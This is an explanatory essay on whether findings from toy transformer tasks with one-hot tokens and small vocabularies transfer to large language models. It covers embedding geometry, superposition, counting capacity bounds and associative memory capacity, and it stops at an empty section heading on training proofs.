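# Do results from toy tasks with one-hot tokens and small vocabularies hold for large language models?

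## What toy tasks simplify about tokens, and what it means for a result to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. All its tokens come from a fixed list called its vocabulary, which commonly contains tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In these layers, each position in the text can use information from the positions before it.

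Much of what researchers believe about how transformers learn comes from systems far smaller than large language models, and the question is which of those results still hold for the large models. In a toy task, a researcher invents a problem with a known rule and a few dozen or a few hundred symbols, trains a small transformer on it from scratch and studies what the transformer has learned. Probably the best-known example is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In the version in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the model receives two numbers and an equals sign and has to output that remainder. Theorists simplify too, and many proofs assume that each token's vector is at right angles to all the others. This is impossible in large language models because their vocabularies have more tokens than their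 embeddings have dimensions.

In a toy task, researchers know the rule, so they know the right answer to every input and can compare the model's inner workings with an algorithm they understand. Modular addition has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so the experimenters could train on 30 per cent of them and test on all the rest, which nobody can do with English. They could also change the prime number or the depth of the model and repeat the experiment. Training a one-layer model on fewer than four thousand examples costs next to nothing, while Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, puts the cost of training a leading model of 2025 at $20 million to $100 million.

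Toy tasks simplify the tokens, but a small model can still be trained on real language. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers with at most two layers, reasoning that it is best to start with the simplest models and work up. Those models were trained on ordinary text, so their tokens were those of real language.

### From token to vector and back

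If the tokens in a vocabulary are numbered from 1 to V, the one-hot vector for a token has V entries, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two one-hot vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and all pairs are equally far apart, so "cat" is no nearer to "cats" than to "seven".

The first step in a transformer uses the embedding matrix, which has a row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the embedding width. Suppose there are four tokens and the width is two, with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The one-hot vector for token 3 is (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by the matrix adds 0 times row 1, 0 times row 2, 1 times row 3 and 0 times row 4, which gives row 3, (−1, 0). Looking up row 3 directly gives the same result, and the textbook chapter *Transformers* describes the multiplication and the lookup as two ways of thinking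 about one step. According to Press, the multiplication takes V × d operations per token and the lookup takes d. Software uses the lookup, which for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, means copying 4,096 numbers instead of doing 131 million multiplications.

Every language model therefore has one-hot inputs in this sense, and Elhage and colleagues write their models' inputs that way. Toy models and real ones differ in what the embedding matrix does with these inputs, not in whether the inputs are one-hot. If the matrix keeps the tokens orthogonal, the rest of the network can tell them apart perfectly. It cannot keep them all orthogonal if it maps them into fewer dimensions than there are tokens.

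The output layer maps the last internal vector, which also has d numbers, back to tokens. It computes the dot product of this vector with one vector per token, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives V scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Some models reuse the embedding matrix for the token vectors, which is called weight tying, while others learn a separate matrix.

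A width d smaller than the vocabulary size V limits even a model with no layers. Such a model embeds a token and goes straight to the output, so at best, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it approximates a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. For GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), that table would have 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. The largest GPT-2 has a width of 1,600, so every row of its table would have to be a mixture of the same 1,600 patterns. A model with d at least equal to V can represent any such table.

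### Five differences that tend to arrive together

Between a typical toy setting and a language model, five things change:

- whether d is at least V or far below it
- whether the embeddings are fixed in advance or learned
- how many tokens there are
- whether they are all equally frequent
- whether they carry meaning

People often group these five together under a phrase such as "small vocabulary", which makes a failure to transfer hard to interpret because any of them could be the cause. Theoretical work has had the same problem. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) reviews earlier mathematical models and finds that none could vary width and vocabulary size separately at finite values, because they let the width go to infinity, take a single token as input, or have no vocabulary. It instead compares embeddings spread continuously over a sphere with embeddings drawn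 from a finite vocabulary.

A set of V mutually orthogonal vectors requires at least V dimensions. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical paper on models that reason in continuous vectors, assumes orthonormal token embeddings, meaning orthogonal and of length one. Its proofs therefore cover only models whose width d is at least the vocabulary size V. The modular addition model meets that condition, with 114 tokens (113 numbers and the equals sign) and a width of 128.

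Language models have vocabularies much larger than their widths. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens and a width of 2,880 for both models. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss, presumably the count before OpenAI added tokens for its chat format. The same report gives the figures for Solar Open and the vocabulary size of DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3's width comes from Press. The figures for Llama 3.1 are in *Transformers*, and those for Llama 2 are in Guha's *Representational Capacity* (2026).

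| Model | Tokens (V) | Width (d) | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition model | 114 | 128 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 128,000 | 16,384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 7,168 | 18 |
| GPT-2 (largest) | 50,257 | 1,600 | 31 |
| Solar Open | 196,608 | 4,096 | 48 |
| gpt-oss | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |

Companies seldom publish the vocabulary size or width of their closed models. Press estimates a vocabulary of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and a width of 16,000 to 20,000 for the leading models of 2025. Within a model family, width grows while the vocabulary stays the same, so the largest models are closer to the toy condition than the smaller ones. For example, a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 tokens for every model in the OPT family, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion.

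A model with room for orthogonal embeddings may not learn them. The modular addition model could have given each of its 114 tokens a separate direction, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that its learned embedding matrix came to store a rotation around a circle for each number. A proof that fixes the embeddings in advance leaves out this part of learning, even where d exceeds V. Learned embeddings in language models are also more crowded than their width suggests. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that a small subset of directions dominates the embedding matrices of several models. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar concentration in their wider models and interpreted it as leaving most dimensions free for later layers.

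The number of tokens matters independently of the width because it determines how much of a task training can cover. With 113 numbers, 30 per cent of all pairs is about 3,800 examples, and a model trained on them is filling in the missing entries of a table. GPT-2's vocabulary gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of which never occur in any text, so a language model is trained on a far smaller share of the possible combinations.

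Toy tasks usually draw their symbols with equal probability, so in a task with 113 symbols, none is rare. Words follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, and Upstage notes the same long tail in token frequencies. If 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common would make up almost 9 per cent of the text, the rarest would appear about once in 570,000 tokens, and the rarer half of the vocabulary would make up 6 per cent of the text.

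Finally, toy symbols are usually arbitrary. Swapping the labels of two symbols throughout a copying task doesn't change the task. Text tokens are related to each other from the start, and training records these relations in the embeddings. Guha finds that variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" form clusters of overlapping vectors. Many text tokens are also only fragments of meaningful units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the token vocabulary a fairly unnatural language for a model to think in, and argues that a main job of the early layers is to merge tokens into meaningful units such as "social security". The modular addition model doesn't need to merge tokens, since each number is one token. Solar Open's tokenizer treats every digit as a separate token, so 113 is three tokens, and the model must combine them before it can add.

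### Four tokens in two dimensions

A vocabulary of just four tokens, "tea", "rain", "king" and "seven", helps show what happens when d falls below V. In four dimensions, each token can have its own axis, with vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The dot product of tea with rain is 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 = 0, and every other pair also gives 0.

Now allow only two dimensions, and use the four rows from the earlier example: tea (1, 0), rain (0, 1), king (−1, 0), seven (0, −1). Tea with rain is still 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, but tea with king is 1×(−1) + 0×0 = −1. The full set is:

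| | tea | rain | king | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **tea** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **rain** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **king** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **seven** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This is superposition, which represents more tokens than there are dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. It does no harm if the model holds one token at a time. The vector for tea gives scores of 1, 0, −1 and 0, so tea scores highest. But suppose the model must hold two tokens at once and does so by adding their vectors. Tea plus rain is (1, 1), which gives scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so both tokens can be identified. Tea plus king is (0, 0), which gives four scores of zero, so neither can be. In four dimensions, tea plus king would be (1, 0, 1, 0), and both could be identified. The error caused by overlapping vectors is called interference.

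The sign of an overlap matters. If the four vectors are spread at angles of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the largest overlap, ignoring signs, shrinks from 1 to 0.71. But tea now has a dot product of +0.71 with rain, so tea alone produces a strong false signal for rain. A network can easily discard negative signals with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. A false positive is harder to remove, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones. The small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) behave as this suggests, though they store features (properties of an input) rather than tokens. Networks with two dimensions stored four features as opposite pairs, as in the table. When five features had to fit, they formed a pentagon, in which neighbours have a positive overlap of 0.31.

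Overlap between feature vectors is tolerable when few features are present at once. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They place red, green and blue at the corners of a triangle in the plane, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue) then both map to the vector (1/3, 0), so they can't be distinguished. If at most two of the three primaries are ever present together, the salmon never occurs and each vector represents exactly one colour.

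### How small the overlap can be

A theorem that goes back to Rankin in 1955 and Welch in 1974 sets a floor under the overlap. In words: if V vectors of length one share d dimensions, and V is larger than d, then at least one pair must overlap by a certain minimum amount, however cleverly anyone arranges them. In symbols, with wᵢ for the vector of token i,

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √[(V − d) / (d(V − 1))], taken over all pairs with i ≠ j.

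The proof starts with a V × V table of all the dot products, like the one above. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to V. Because the vectors live in d dimensions, the table has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which also add up to V. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d × (V/d)² = V²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the V ones on the diagonal leaves at least V(V − d)/d, spread over the V(V − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their average square is therefore at least (V − d)/(d(V − 1)), and the largest square is at least as large as the average.

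For three vectors in the plane, the lower bound on the largest overlap is 1/2, which the colour triangle meets exactly. For four, the bound is 0.58, but the best possible arrangement is the evenly spread lines, at 0.71. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the condition for meeting the bound: the vectors form an equiangular tight frame, a set that covers all directions evenly and in which every pair overlaps by the same amount.

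The floor is low for real models, at 0.025 for GPT-2, 0.019 for gpt-oss and 0.007 for Llama 3.1 405B. When V is much larger than d, the floor is close to 1/√d and barely depends on vocabulary size. Expanding Llama 2 7B's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 200,000 would raise the floor only from 0.0146 to 0.0155. So geometry alone does not make a large vocabulary unworkable. Problems arise when many small overlaps add up, or when training leaves the vectors much closer together than they need to be.

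To measure crowding in dozens of open models, Guha scaled each model's token embeddings to length one, computed the overlap of every pair, and took the mean plus two standard deviations as a threshold. The models fell into two groups. In one, mostly wider models, the threshold was below 0.1. For Llama 2 7B it was 0.0645, about twice the 0.031 expected for random vectors of the same width, but its embeddings are still close to orthogonal. In the other group, mostly narrower models with tied weights, the threshold exceeded 0.2 and the average overlap was between 0.1 and 0.9. Guha concludes that these models do not use superposition in their embeddings. That seems too strong, because they too have more tokens than dimensions, and a high average may only mean that all the vectors share a common component. In a tied output layer, such a component adds the same amount to every score, which does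 not change the softmax output. Still, a proof that treats language-model embeddings as nearly orthogonal describes some models much better than others.

### Three grades of transfer

A toy result can hold for language models in at least three senses. In the least demanding sense, the language model shows the same behaviour, succeeding, failing or improving under the same conditions as the toy model. In a more demanding sense, it also uses the same mechanism, so its parts do the job in the way researchers found in the toy model. In the third sense, both models follow the same quantitative law, for example an error that falls in proportion to 1/d.

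Outputs are enough to establish the behaviour but not the mechanism, because different algorithms can give the same answers. For example, a language model that adds correctly may or may not use rotations. To establish the mechanism, researchers need causal interventions, in which they change or remove an internal activation and check whether the output shifts as the proposed mechanism predicts. To establish a law, they need measurements at several sizes, since almost any curve can be made to pass through one point.

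The terms used in a study can imply more than the study claims. Crosbie and Shutova, in a passage reproduced in *Transformers*, looked for induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. They identified the heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens, and they note in a footnote that these are "behavioural" induction heads and that identifying a true one requires mechanistic verification. The grades of transfer also have no strict order, since a law can carry over even if the mechanism behind it differs, and a mechanism can carry over while its numbers change.

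### What toy results claim

The evidence needed to show that a result transfers also depends on what the toy work was meant to show. Some toy work shows that a mechanism can exist, usually by writing down weights that implement it. If the construction relies on orthogonal tokens, it has to be rebuilt with d far below V, and the interference must be shown to stay small enough. Even then, the construction wouldn't show that training finds those weights.

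A claim that models do learn a mechanism rests on evidence from trained networks. The modular addition experiments provide strong evidence for small models, because the pattern of learning recurred across architectures and prime numbers. But repeating the same task cannot show what a network learns from text. For language models, the toy result suggests a hypothesis about where to look, which has to be tested in a language model.

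A proof that a certain network cannot handle a task with a hundred symbols normally also rules out 50,000 symbols for that network, because the larger task contains the smaller one. Success with a hundred symbols, however, does not guarantee success with 50,000. The proof also may not apply to a language model, which has more layers and more width and can write out intermediate steps, any of which may lift the restriction. A failed training run is weaker evidence than a proof because it shows only that one procedure did not find a solution, and a single working model is enough to refute a general claim of impossibility.

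Toy tasks also serve as inexpensive trials for comparing designs. For this purpose, only the ranking of the designs needs to carry over, not their absolute scores, but rankings can change with scale. Vocabulary size is one example. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a Spanish cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, uses a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, partly because the embedding matrix took up about 20 per cent of the model at that size and would have taken up about 33 per cent with 32,000 tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, by OpenAI's count, the embedding and output matrices for 201,088 tokens together make up 1 per cent of the parameters. Upstage calls the overhead negligible at that scale and chose 196,608 tokens for its own model.

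## Capacity proofs: what changes when there are more tokens than embedding dimensions

A construction that gives each token its own axis stops working as written when the embedding dimension d is smaller than the vocabulary size V. How much the model loses depends on how many overlapping vectors it has to add together and how exact the answer must be. Counting is hard because the model must combine every token in a sequence and produce an exact whole number. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study two counting tasks. In query count, the model reports how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. In most frequent element, it reports how often the most common token occurs. In the revised version of the paper, they claim a sharp transition at d = V.

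### Counting with one axis per token

Take the sequence "tea king tea rain tea". The last token, tea, appears three times, so the correct query count is 3. Suppose the embedding has four dimensions, one each for tea, rain, king and seven, in that order. An attention head computes a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, and here it can weight all five positions equally. The result is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), which is each token's count divided by the sequence length. The transformer then adds the last token's own vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives (1.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It has one hidden unit per token, which subtracts 1 from that token's entry and replaces a negative result with zero. That leaves (0.6, 0, 0, 0), since no average exceeds 1 and only the query token received the extra 1. Multiplying 0.6 by the length, 5, gives 3.

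Yehudai and colleagues prove that one transformer layer, with one head and a feed-forward layer of width d, can count with such a histogram at any sequence length if d is at least V. The extraction step above follows *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025), which calls the method inventory-based counting because the feed-forward layer has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The model also needs the sequence length, because writing a sequence twice doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged.

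In the two-dimensional arrangement from the previous section, tea is (1, 0), rain is (0, 1) and king is (−1, 0). The five vectors add up to (2, 1). The reading for tea is 2 instead of 3, because the king vector cancels one of the tea vectors, and the reading for king is −2 instead of 1.

The Welch bound makes some such error unavoidable. Once V is at least 2d, some pair of tokens must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). If those two tokens each fill half of a sequence of length n, the reading is off by at least n / (2√(2d − 1)). Yehudai and colleagues state the error as order √n, which matches this expression when n equals d, as in their proof. For a model of fixed width, the error grows faster, in direct proportion to n.

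This is a worst case. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the largest overlap is at least 0.0146, so a sequence of 1,000 tokens split evenly between the two tokens that overlap most would make the count wrong by about 7. If the 1,000 tokens were mostly different and their embeddings random, positive and negative overlaps would largely cancel. The typical error would then be √(1,000/4,096), or about 0.5, which is where rounding to the nearest whole number begins to fail. The theorem also applies only to this method of counting, in which attention gives every token equal weight.

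### Letting attention do the comparing

Yehudai and colleagues describe another method, CountAttend, which works once d exceeds roughly log V. The query token gives a high attention score to copies of itself and a low score to everything else. Attention weights add to 1, so if the query is "tea" and "tea" appears three times in the sequence, each copy receives a weight of about 1/3. A marker on the last position lets the model read that position's own weight, and the feed-forward layer must then convert 1/3 into the count, 3. Overlap between the embeddings of different tokens has little effect, because the softmax shrinks the weight of any token that matches imperfectly.

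To compute the inverse, the construction uses four hidden units for each possible count, so the feed-forward layer grows in proportion to the longest sequence. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a layer of this kind cannot be much smaller. Its output is made up of straight segments, and approximating 1/x closely enough to distinguish 99 from 100, whose inverses differ by about 0.0001, takes a number of segments proportional to n. The attention scores must also grow with log n.

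Part of this feed-forward width is needed only because the model must give the count as a single number. Behrens and colleagues instead treat each possible count as a separate class with its own score, and they show that one hidden unit is then enough. In their relation-based counting, a special token at the start of the sequence receives a share of the attention. If it scores as high as a matching token, its share is 1/(c + 1) when there are c matches. The output layer can divide the range of possible shares into intervals, one per count, without computing an inverse. A language model also writes its answer as a token and has an output score for each one, so it doesn't need extra feed-forward width for the inversion. It still has to distinguish smaller and smaller differences in attention share as the counts grow.

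### The most frequent token

The lower bound for most frequent element is stronger in one respect, since it holds for any embeddings and any feed-forward layer. The proof uses a problem from communication theory in which Alice and Bob each hold a set and must find out whether the sets share an item. Alice writes her items as the first half of a sequence and Bob writes his as the second, using the same token for the same item. A token appears twice only if the sets share an item, so a model that can tell a highest count of 2 from a highest count of 1 solves their problem. In a one-layer transformer, everything Bob learns about Alice's half passes through the attention heads, which carry about d × h × p bits for h heads, width d and p bits per number. The problem is known to require a number of bits proportional to the size of the sets, so d × h × p must grow at least in proportion to V or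 n, whichever is smaller.

This bound does not imply a threshold at d = V. At the width of gpt-oss, 2,880, and with 16 bits per number, a single full-width head carries 46,080 bits. Up to a constant factor, the bound therefore becomes restrictive only for sequences with tens of thousands of different tokens. It also applies only to one-layer models, because in a deeper model every position can pass information on. Conversely, Yehudai and colleagues show that d = V is enough for one layer with a feed-forward layer whose width grows with V², and that a two-layer design avoids this width.

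For deeper networks they rely on smoothness instead. Some two of the V embeddings must lie close together, so a sequence filled with one of them looks much like a sequence filled with the other. If the correct counts differ widely, the network has to react strongly to a small change in its input. The resulting bound on the counting error is

error ≥ N/2 − K × R / (V^(1/d) − 1),

where N is the number of repeated tokens, R limits the length of the embeddings and K limits how strongly the whole network can amplify a difference. Yehudai and colleagues write that V^(1/d) approaches 1 as V grows with d fixed. It is the other way round: the term grows with V and approaches 1 as d grows. For gpt-oss, V^(1/d) − 1 is 0.0042, and doubling the vocabulary would raise it only to 0.0045. The bound then says nothing until N exceeds about 470 times K × R, and K compounds over the layers. Nothing in the formula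 changes abruptly at d = V either. The claim that crowding forces a network's weights to grow polynomially with V has the same weakness, since the exponent is 1/d.

### What trained models did

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on the query count task with widths of 16, 32 and 64, sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, and vocabulary sizes (V) from 16 to 512. They repeated each run with five random seeds and divided the error by the expected count, which shrinks as V grows. Errors were low for small vocabularies and rose with V until the models did no better than a rule that always guesses the average count. Errors stayed low up to larger vocabularies in wider models and, at a width of 64 and a length of 100, in models with more layers and heads, but they eventually rose in the same way in all of these models.

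The abstract describes a "strict performance drop at the theoretical threshold", but the results section reports that performance degrades "steadily" as the vocabulary expands, and that the models reach the guessing rule once V is sufficiently above d. This gradual decline supports the view that crowding makes counting harder, but not that performance drops abruptly at d = V.

Other results suggest that crowding is only part of the difficulty. On the most-frequent-element task, models with three layers and three heads barely beat guessing even with 16 distinct tokens, although every width tested was large enough for orthogonal embeddings and a solution exists in theory. Models trained on sequences of length 50 with 32 distinct tokens also failed on longer sequences of the same tokens. The models evidently did not learn a general counting method even where one existed.

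The tests of pretrained models are even further from the theorem. Yehudai and colleagues gave arrays of integers to four small models from 2024 (Phi 3.5 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B) and asked how many times one of the integers appeared, requiring only a number in reply. Errors grew with the length of the array, severely for Llama and Gemma and much less for Qwen and Phi. For Qwen and Phi, errors grew more when the array had more distinct integers.

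But the arrays contained only 2, 4 or 8 distinct values, and none was longer than 30 items. The four models have widths between 2,048 and 3,072, so the number of tokens to count was always far below d. Yehudai and colleagues write in their introduction that they tested Gemini and Gemma models and that counting got worse as the vocabulary grew towards the size of a natural-language vocabulary, but their experimental details list only these four models and these small vocabularies.

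The full vocabularies of these models exceed their widths, so the embeddings of the integers overlap. A linear map can still separate eight overlapping vectors exactly as long as none is a linear combination of the others, which is easy to satisfy in 2,048 dimensions. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini have the same width, 3,072, yet Phi did far better. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since Phi learned mostly from curated synthetic text. Gemma still made errors when it wrote out its reasoning, such as inventing the output of a program it could not run or inserting an item that was not in the array. The theorem does not by itself explain these bookkeeping errors.

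### Accurate counting with d below V

Behrens and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a hard limit at d = V. They trained one-layer models to report how many times each token in a sequence occurs, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, each sequence had ten positions, and the models learned their embeddings. They varied the embedding dimension and the number of hidden units from 1 to 128. Several designs reached almost perfect accuracy with fewer than 32 embedding dimensions.

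Counts are whole numbers, so an error does no harm until it carries a reading past the midpoint between two of them. For a model that averages all tokens equally and has a hidden unit for each, Behrens and colleagues show that the following width suffices, assuming that the embeddings are spread as evenly as the Welch bound allows:

d ≥ V(2n − 3)² / (V − 1 + (2n − 3)²).

With 32 tokens and ten positions, this gives 29 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the number of tokens. But the required width levels off as V grows. For ten positions it never exceeds 289, even with 200,000 tokens. For thirty positions and the same vocabulary, it is about 3,200. When the vocabulary is large, the required width therefore depends far more on sequence length than on vocabulary size. Embeddings that meet the Welch bound may not exist for a given V and d, and random embeddings need more width, by a factor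 that grows with log V.

The softmax reduces the requirement further. A model can raise the contrast between matching and other tokens until the interference is as low as its numerical precision permits, so a width of about log₂ V plus a small constant is enough. For 32 tokens, that is seven or eight dimensions, close to the smallest successful models that training produced. Behrens and colleagues built a four-dimensional solution by hand, but it needs extreme precision and training never produced it. For sequences of 30 tokens, the trained models did worse on the same training budget, even at sizes where solutions exist. Two-layer models showed much the same pattern as one-layer models.

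### When the vocabulary is too small

A toy task can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model may have more dimensions than its tokens can use. Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, call this the vocabulary bottleneck. The embeddings of V one-hot tokens span at most V dimensions, however wide the network is. They measure a network's ability to relate one half of its input to the other by its separation rank, the smallest number of terms needed to write the output as a sum of products of a function of one half and a function of the other. For a simplified transformer without softmax or feed-forward layers, they prove that the logarithm of the separation rank grows at most in proportion to depth times the smaller of the width and the rank of the embedding matrix. Once the width reaches the embedding rank, widening the network further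 does not raise this bound, but adding layers does.

They then tested ordinary transformers on English text, comparing 24 with 48 layers at equal parameter counts. With vocabularies of 257 and 500 tokens, the deeper networks began to outperform the shallower ones around when the shallower networks' width reached the vocabulary size. For 500 tokens, this happened at a width of 408. With 2,000 tokens, more than the width of the networks, the advantage of depth disappeared. When the embedding matrix for those 2,000 tokens was restricted to rank 500, the advantage returned at a width of 504. This suggests that the low rank causes the effect, rather than the way a small vocabulary splits the text.

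Wies and colleagues say that the bottleneck rarely affects language models, since their vocabulary size V exceeds the embedding dimension d. But a toy model of width 128 trained on 32 symbols is well inside the bottleneck, so a finding that extra layers help it more than extra width may reverse with a normal vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary is about 25 times the size of the 2,000-token one that Wies and colleagues used, yet depth began to help at nearly the same point for both.

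### Memories that tolerate overlap

Many one-hot constructions store associations, for example from each country to its capital, and these survive the loss of orthogonality far better than counting does. Let e(x) be the vector of an input token and u(y) the vector of an output token. The outer product of u(y) and e(x) is a d × d table in which each entry is an entry of u(y) multiplied by an entry of e(x). To store N pairs, the model adds up N such tables in one matrix W. To recall the partner of x, it multiplies W by e(x) and compares the result with every output vector. The score of a candidate y is

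score(y) = Σ [u(y) · u(f(x′))] × [e(x′) · e(x)],

where the sum runs over all the stored inputs x′, and f(x′) is the partner of x′.

With one-hot vectors, every term except the one for x contains a zero, so recall is exact. With random vectors of length about one, different tokens overlap by roughly 1/√d, as Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Birth of a Transformer*. The correct answer still receives a signal of about 1 from the pair that contains x. For a wrong answer, nearly every term is a product of two such overlaps, so its size is about 1/d and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. N such terms add up to noise of about √N/d.

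The correct answer has to beat the highest of its N competitors, and the highest of N random scores is about √(2 ln N) times the typical one. Recall should therefore work as long as √(2N ln N)/d is below 1, or

d² > 2N ln N.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that this rough calculation gives the exact threshold for large d. Some matrix almost certainly recalls all N pairs if d² is above the threshold by any fixed percentage, and none does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage. The plain sum of outer products is not quite the best matrix, and their proof for it requires d² > 8N ln N. They reach the better constant by setting aside a small block of dimensions to repair the pairs that fail. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently found the same constant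 using a simplified version of the problem.

A one-hot memory with d dimensions holds only d pairs, as Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. At a width of 4,096, it holds 4,096 pairs, whereas the formula for random vectors gives about 630,000. The orthogonal toy model underestimates capacity here because overlapping vectors let the memory use all d² entries of its matrix.

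Suppose one matrix had to map every token in the vocabulary to a different token. The ratio d²/(V ln V) would have to exceed 2 for any matrix to do this, and a ratio of 8 would be enough for the plain sum. The ratio is 178 for Llama 3.1 405B, 51 for Llama 2 7B, 4.7 for the largest GPT-2 and 3.4 for gpt-oss. All four models therefore have room for such a map if their vectors behave like random ones, though the largest GPT-2 and gpt-oss might need something better than the plain sum. Capacity is higher still if later layers can refine a rough answer. Barnfield and colleagues' formula implies that a matrix of width 4,096 can store at least 2 million pairs and place nearly every correct answer in the top 1 per cent of candidates.

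### What lowers the capacity

These figures assume that each input has a different output. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies memories in which many inputs share a few outputs, and finds that a matrix of the same size then holds only on the order of d pairs. The reason follows from the derivation above. If N inputs are divided equally among M outputs, N/M of the stored pairs support each wrong answer. For those pairs the output overlap is 1 instead of 1/√d, so they produce noise of about √(N/(Md)). With five outputs, the noise is as strong as the signal when N is about 5d. A one-to-one toy task therefore makes a memory's capacity look much larger than it would be for a question such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

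The error also depends on how often each token appears. Cabannes and colleagues find that when the k-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, the best policy for random embeddings is to store roughly the d most common inputs and leave out the rest. The error then falls as d^(1−α), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 2 that is 1/d, while the error of a memory that stores every input in proportion to its frequency falls only as d^(−1/4).

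All of these limits hold only when the embeddings are fixed. When Cabannes and colleagues trained the embeddings too, two dimensions were enough to classify 100 inputs into five or ten outputs without error, because training moved the embeddings of inputs with the same output to the same place. They consider this unrealistic for a transformer, in which many components use the same embeddings for different purposes.

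Nichani and colleagues extend the argument from a single matrix to a one-layer transformer. In their task, a sequence contains a subject, a relation and many irrelevant tokens, and the model must give the right answer for that subject and relation. They prove that, with random embeddings, the model can answer every question if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. An information-theoretic bound shows that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the number of facts stored at 99 per cent accuracy grew linearly with the number of parameters across many model shapes. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who observed near-linear growth in transformer language models trained on synthetic facts. This is some evidence that the scaling also holds in language models, but not that those models store facts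 as outer products.

The same proof also shows why memory and counting scale so differently with the embedding dimension d. A d × d matrix can store on the order of d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, but a single vector can hold only about d tokens at once before they become unreadable. Recall starts from one clean token and only has to give the right answer the highest score, while computing a histogram means recovering an exact count from one vector that combines the whole sequence.

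### Varying d and V together

*Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, which keeps both d and V finite, studies how many examples a model needs to learn a rule, rather than how many pairs it can store. A "teacher" network with random weights labels sequences of random tokens, and a "student" of the same form learns from the labels. The model has one d × d matrix for each position in the sequence, and the embeddings are random and fixed.

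The number of examples required per position grows roughly with the square of the embedding width d or the vocabulary size V, whichever is smaller. With 16 tokens, widening the model from 16 to 32 dimensions no longer changed the learning curve, since the tokens could not fill the extra dimensions. With 128 tokens and widths below 128, each increase in width raised the number of examples required. This matches the finding of Wies and colleagues that width beyond the vocabulary size goes unused. When V exceeds d, as in language models, the number of examples depends mainly on width, and vocabulary size has a smaller effect through the arrangement of the vectors.

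That arrangement also determines the order of learning. The best possible student first learns the directions in which the vocabulary vectors vary most, even though the teacher favours no direction. The effect was strongest when d was close to V. It nearly vanished when V was much larger, because many random vectors spread almost evenly in all directions. The calculation uses an approximation from statistical physics and random embeddings, so it does not show what happens in language models, where a few directions often dominate the learned embedding matrix.

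## Training proofs: fixed embeddings, learned embeddings and word frequencies

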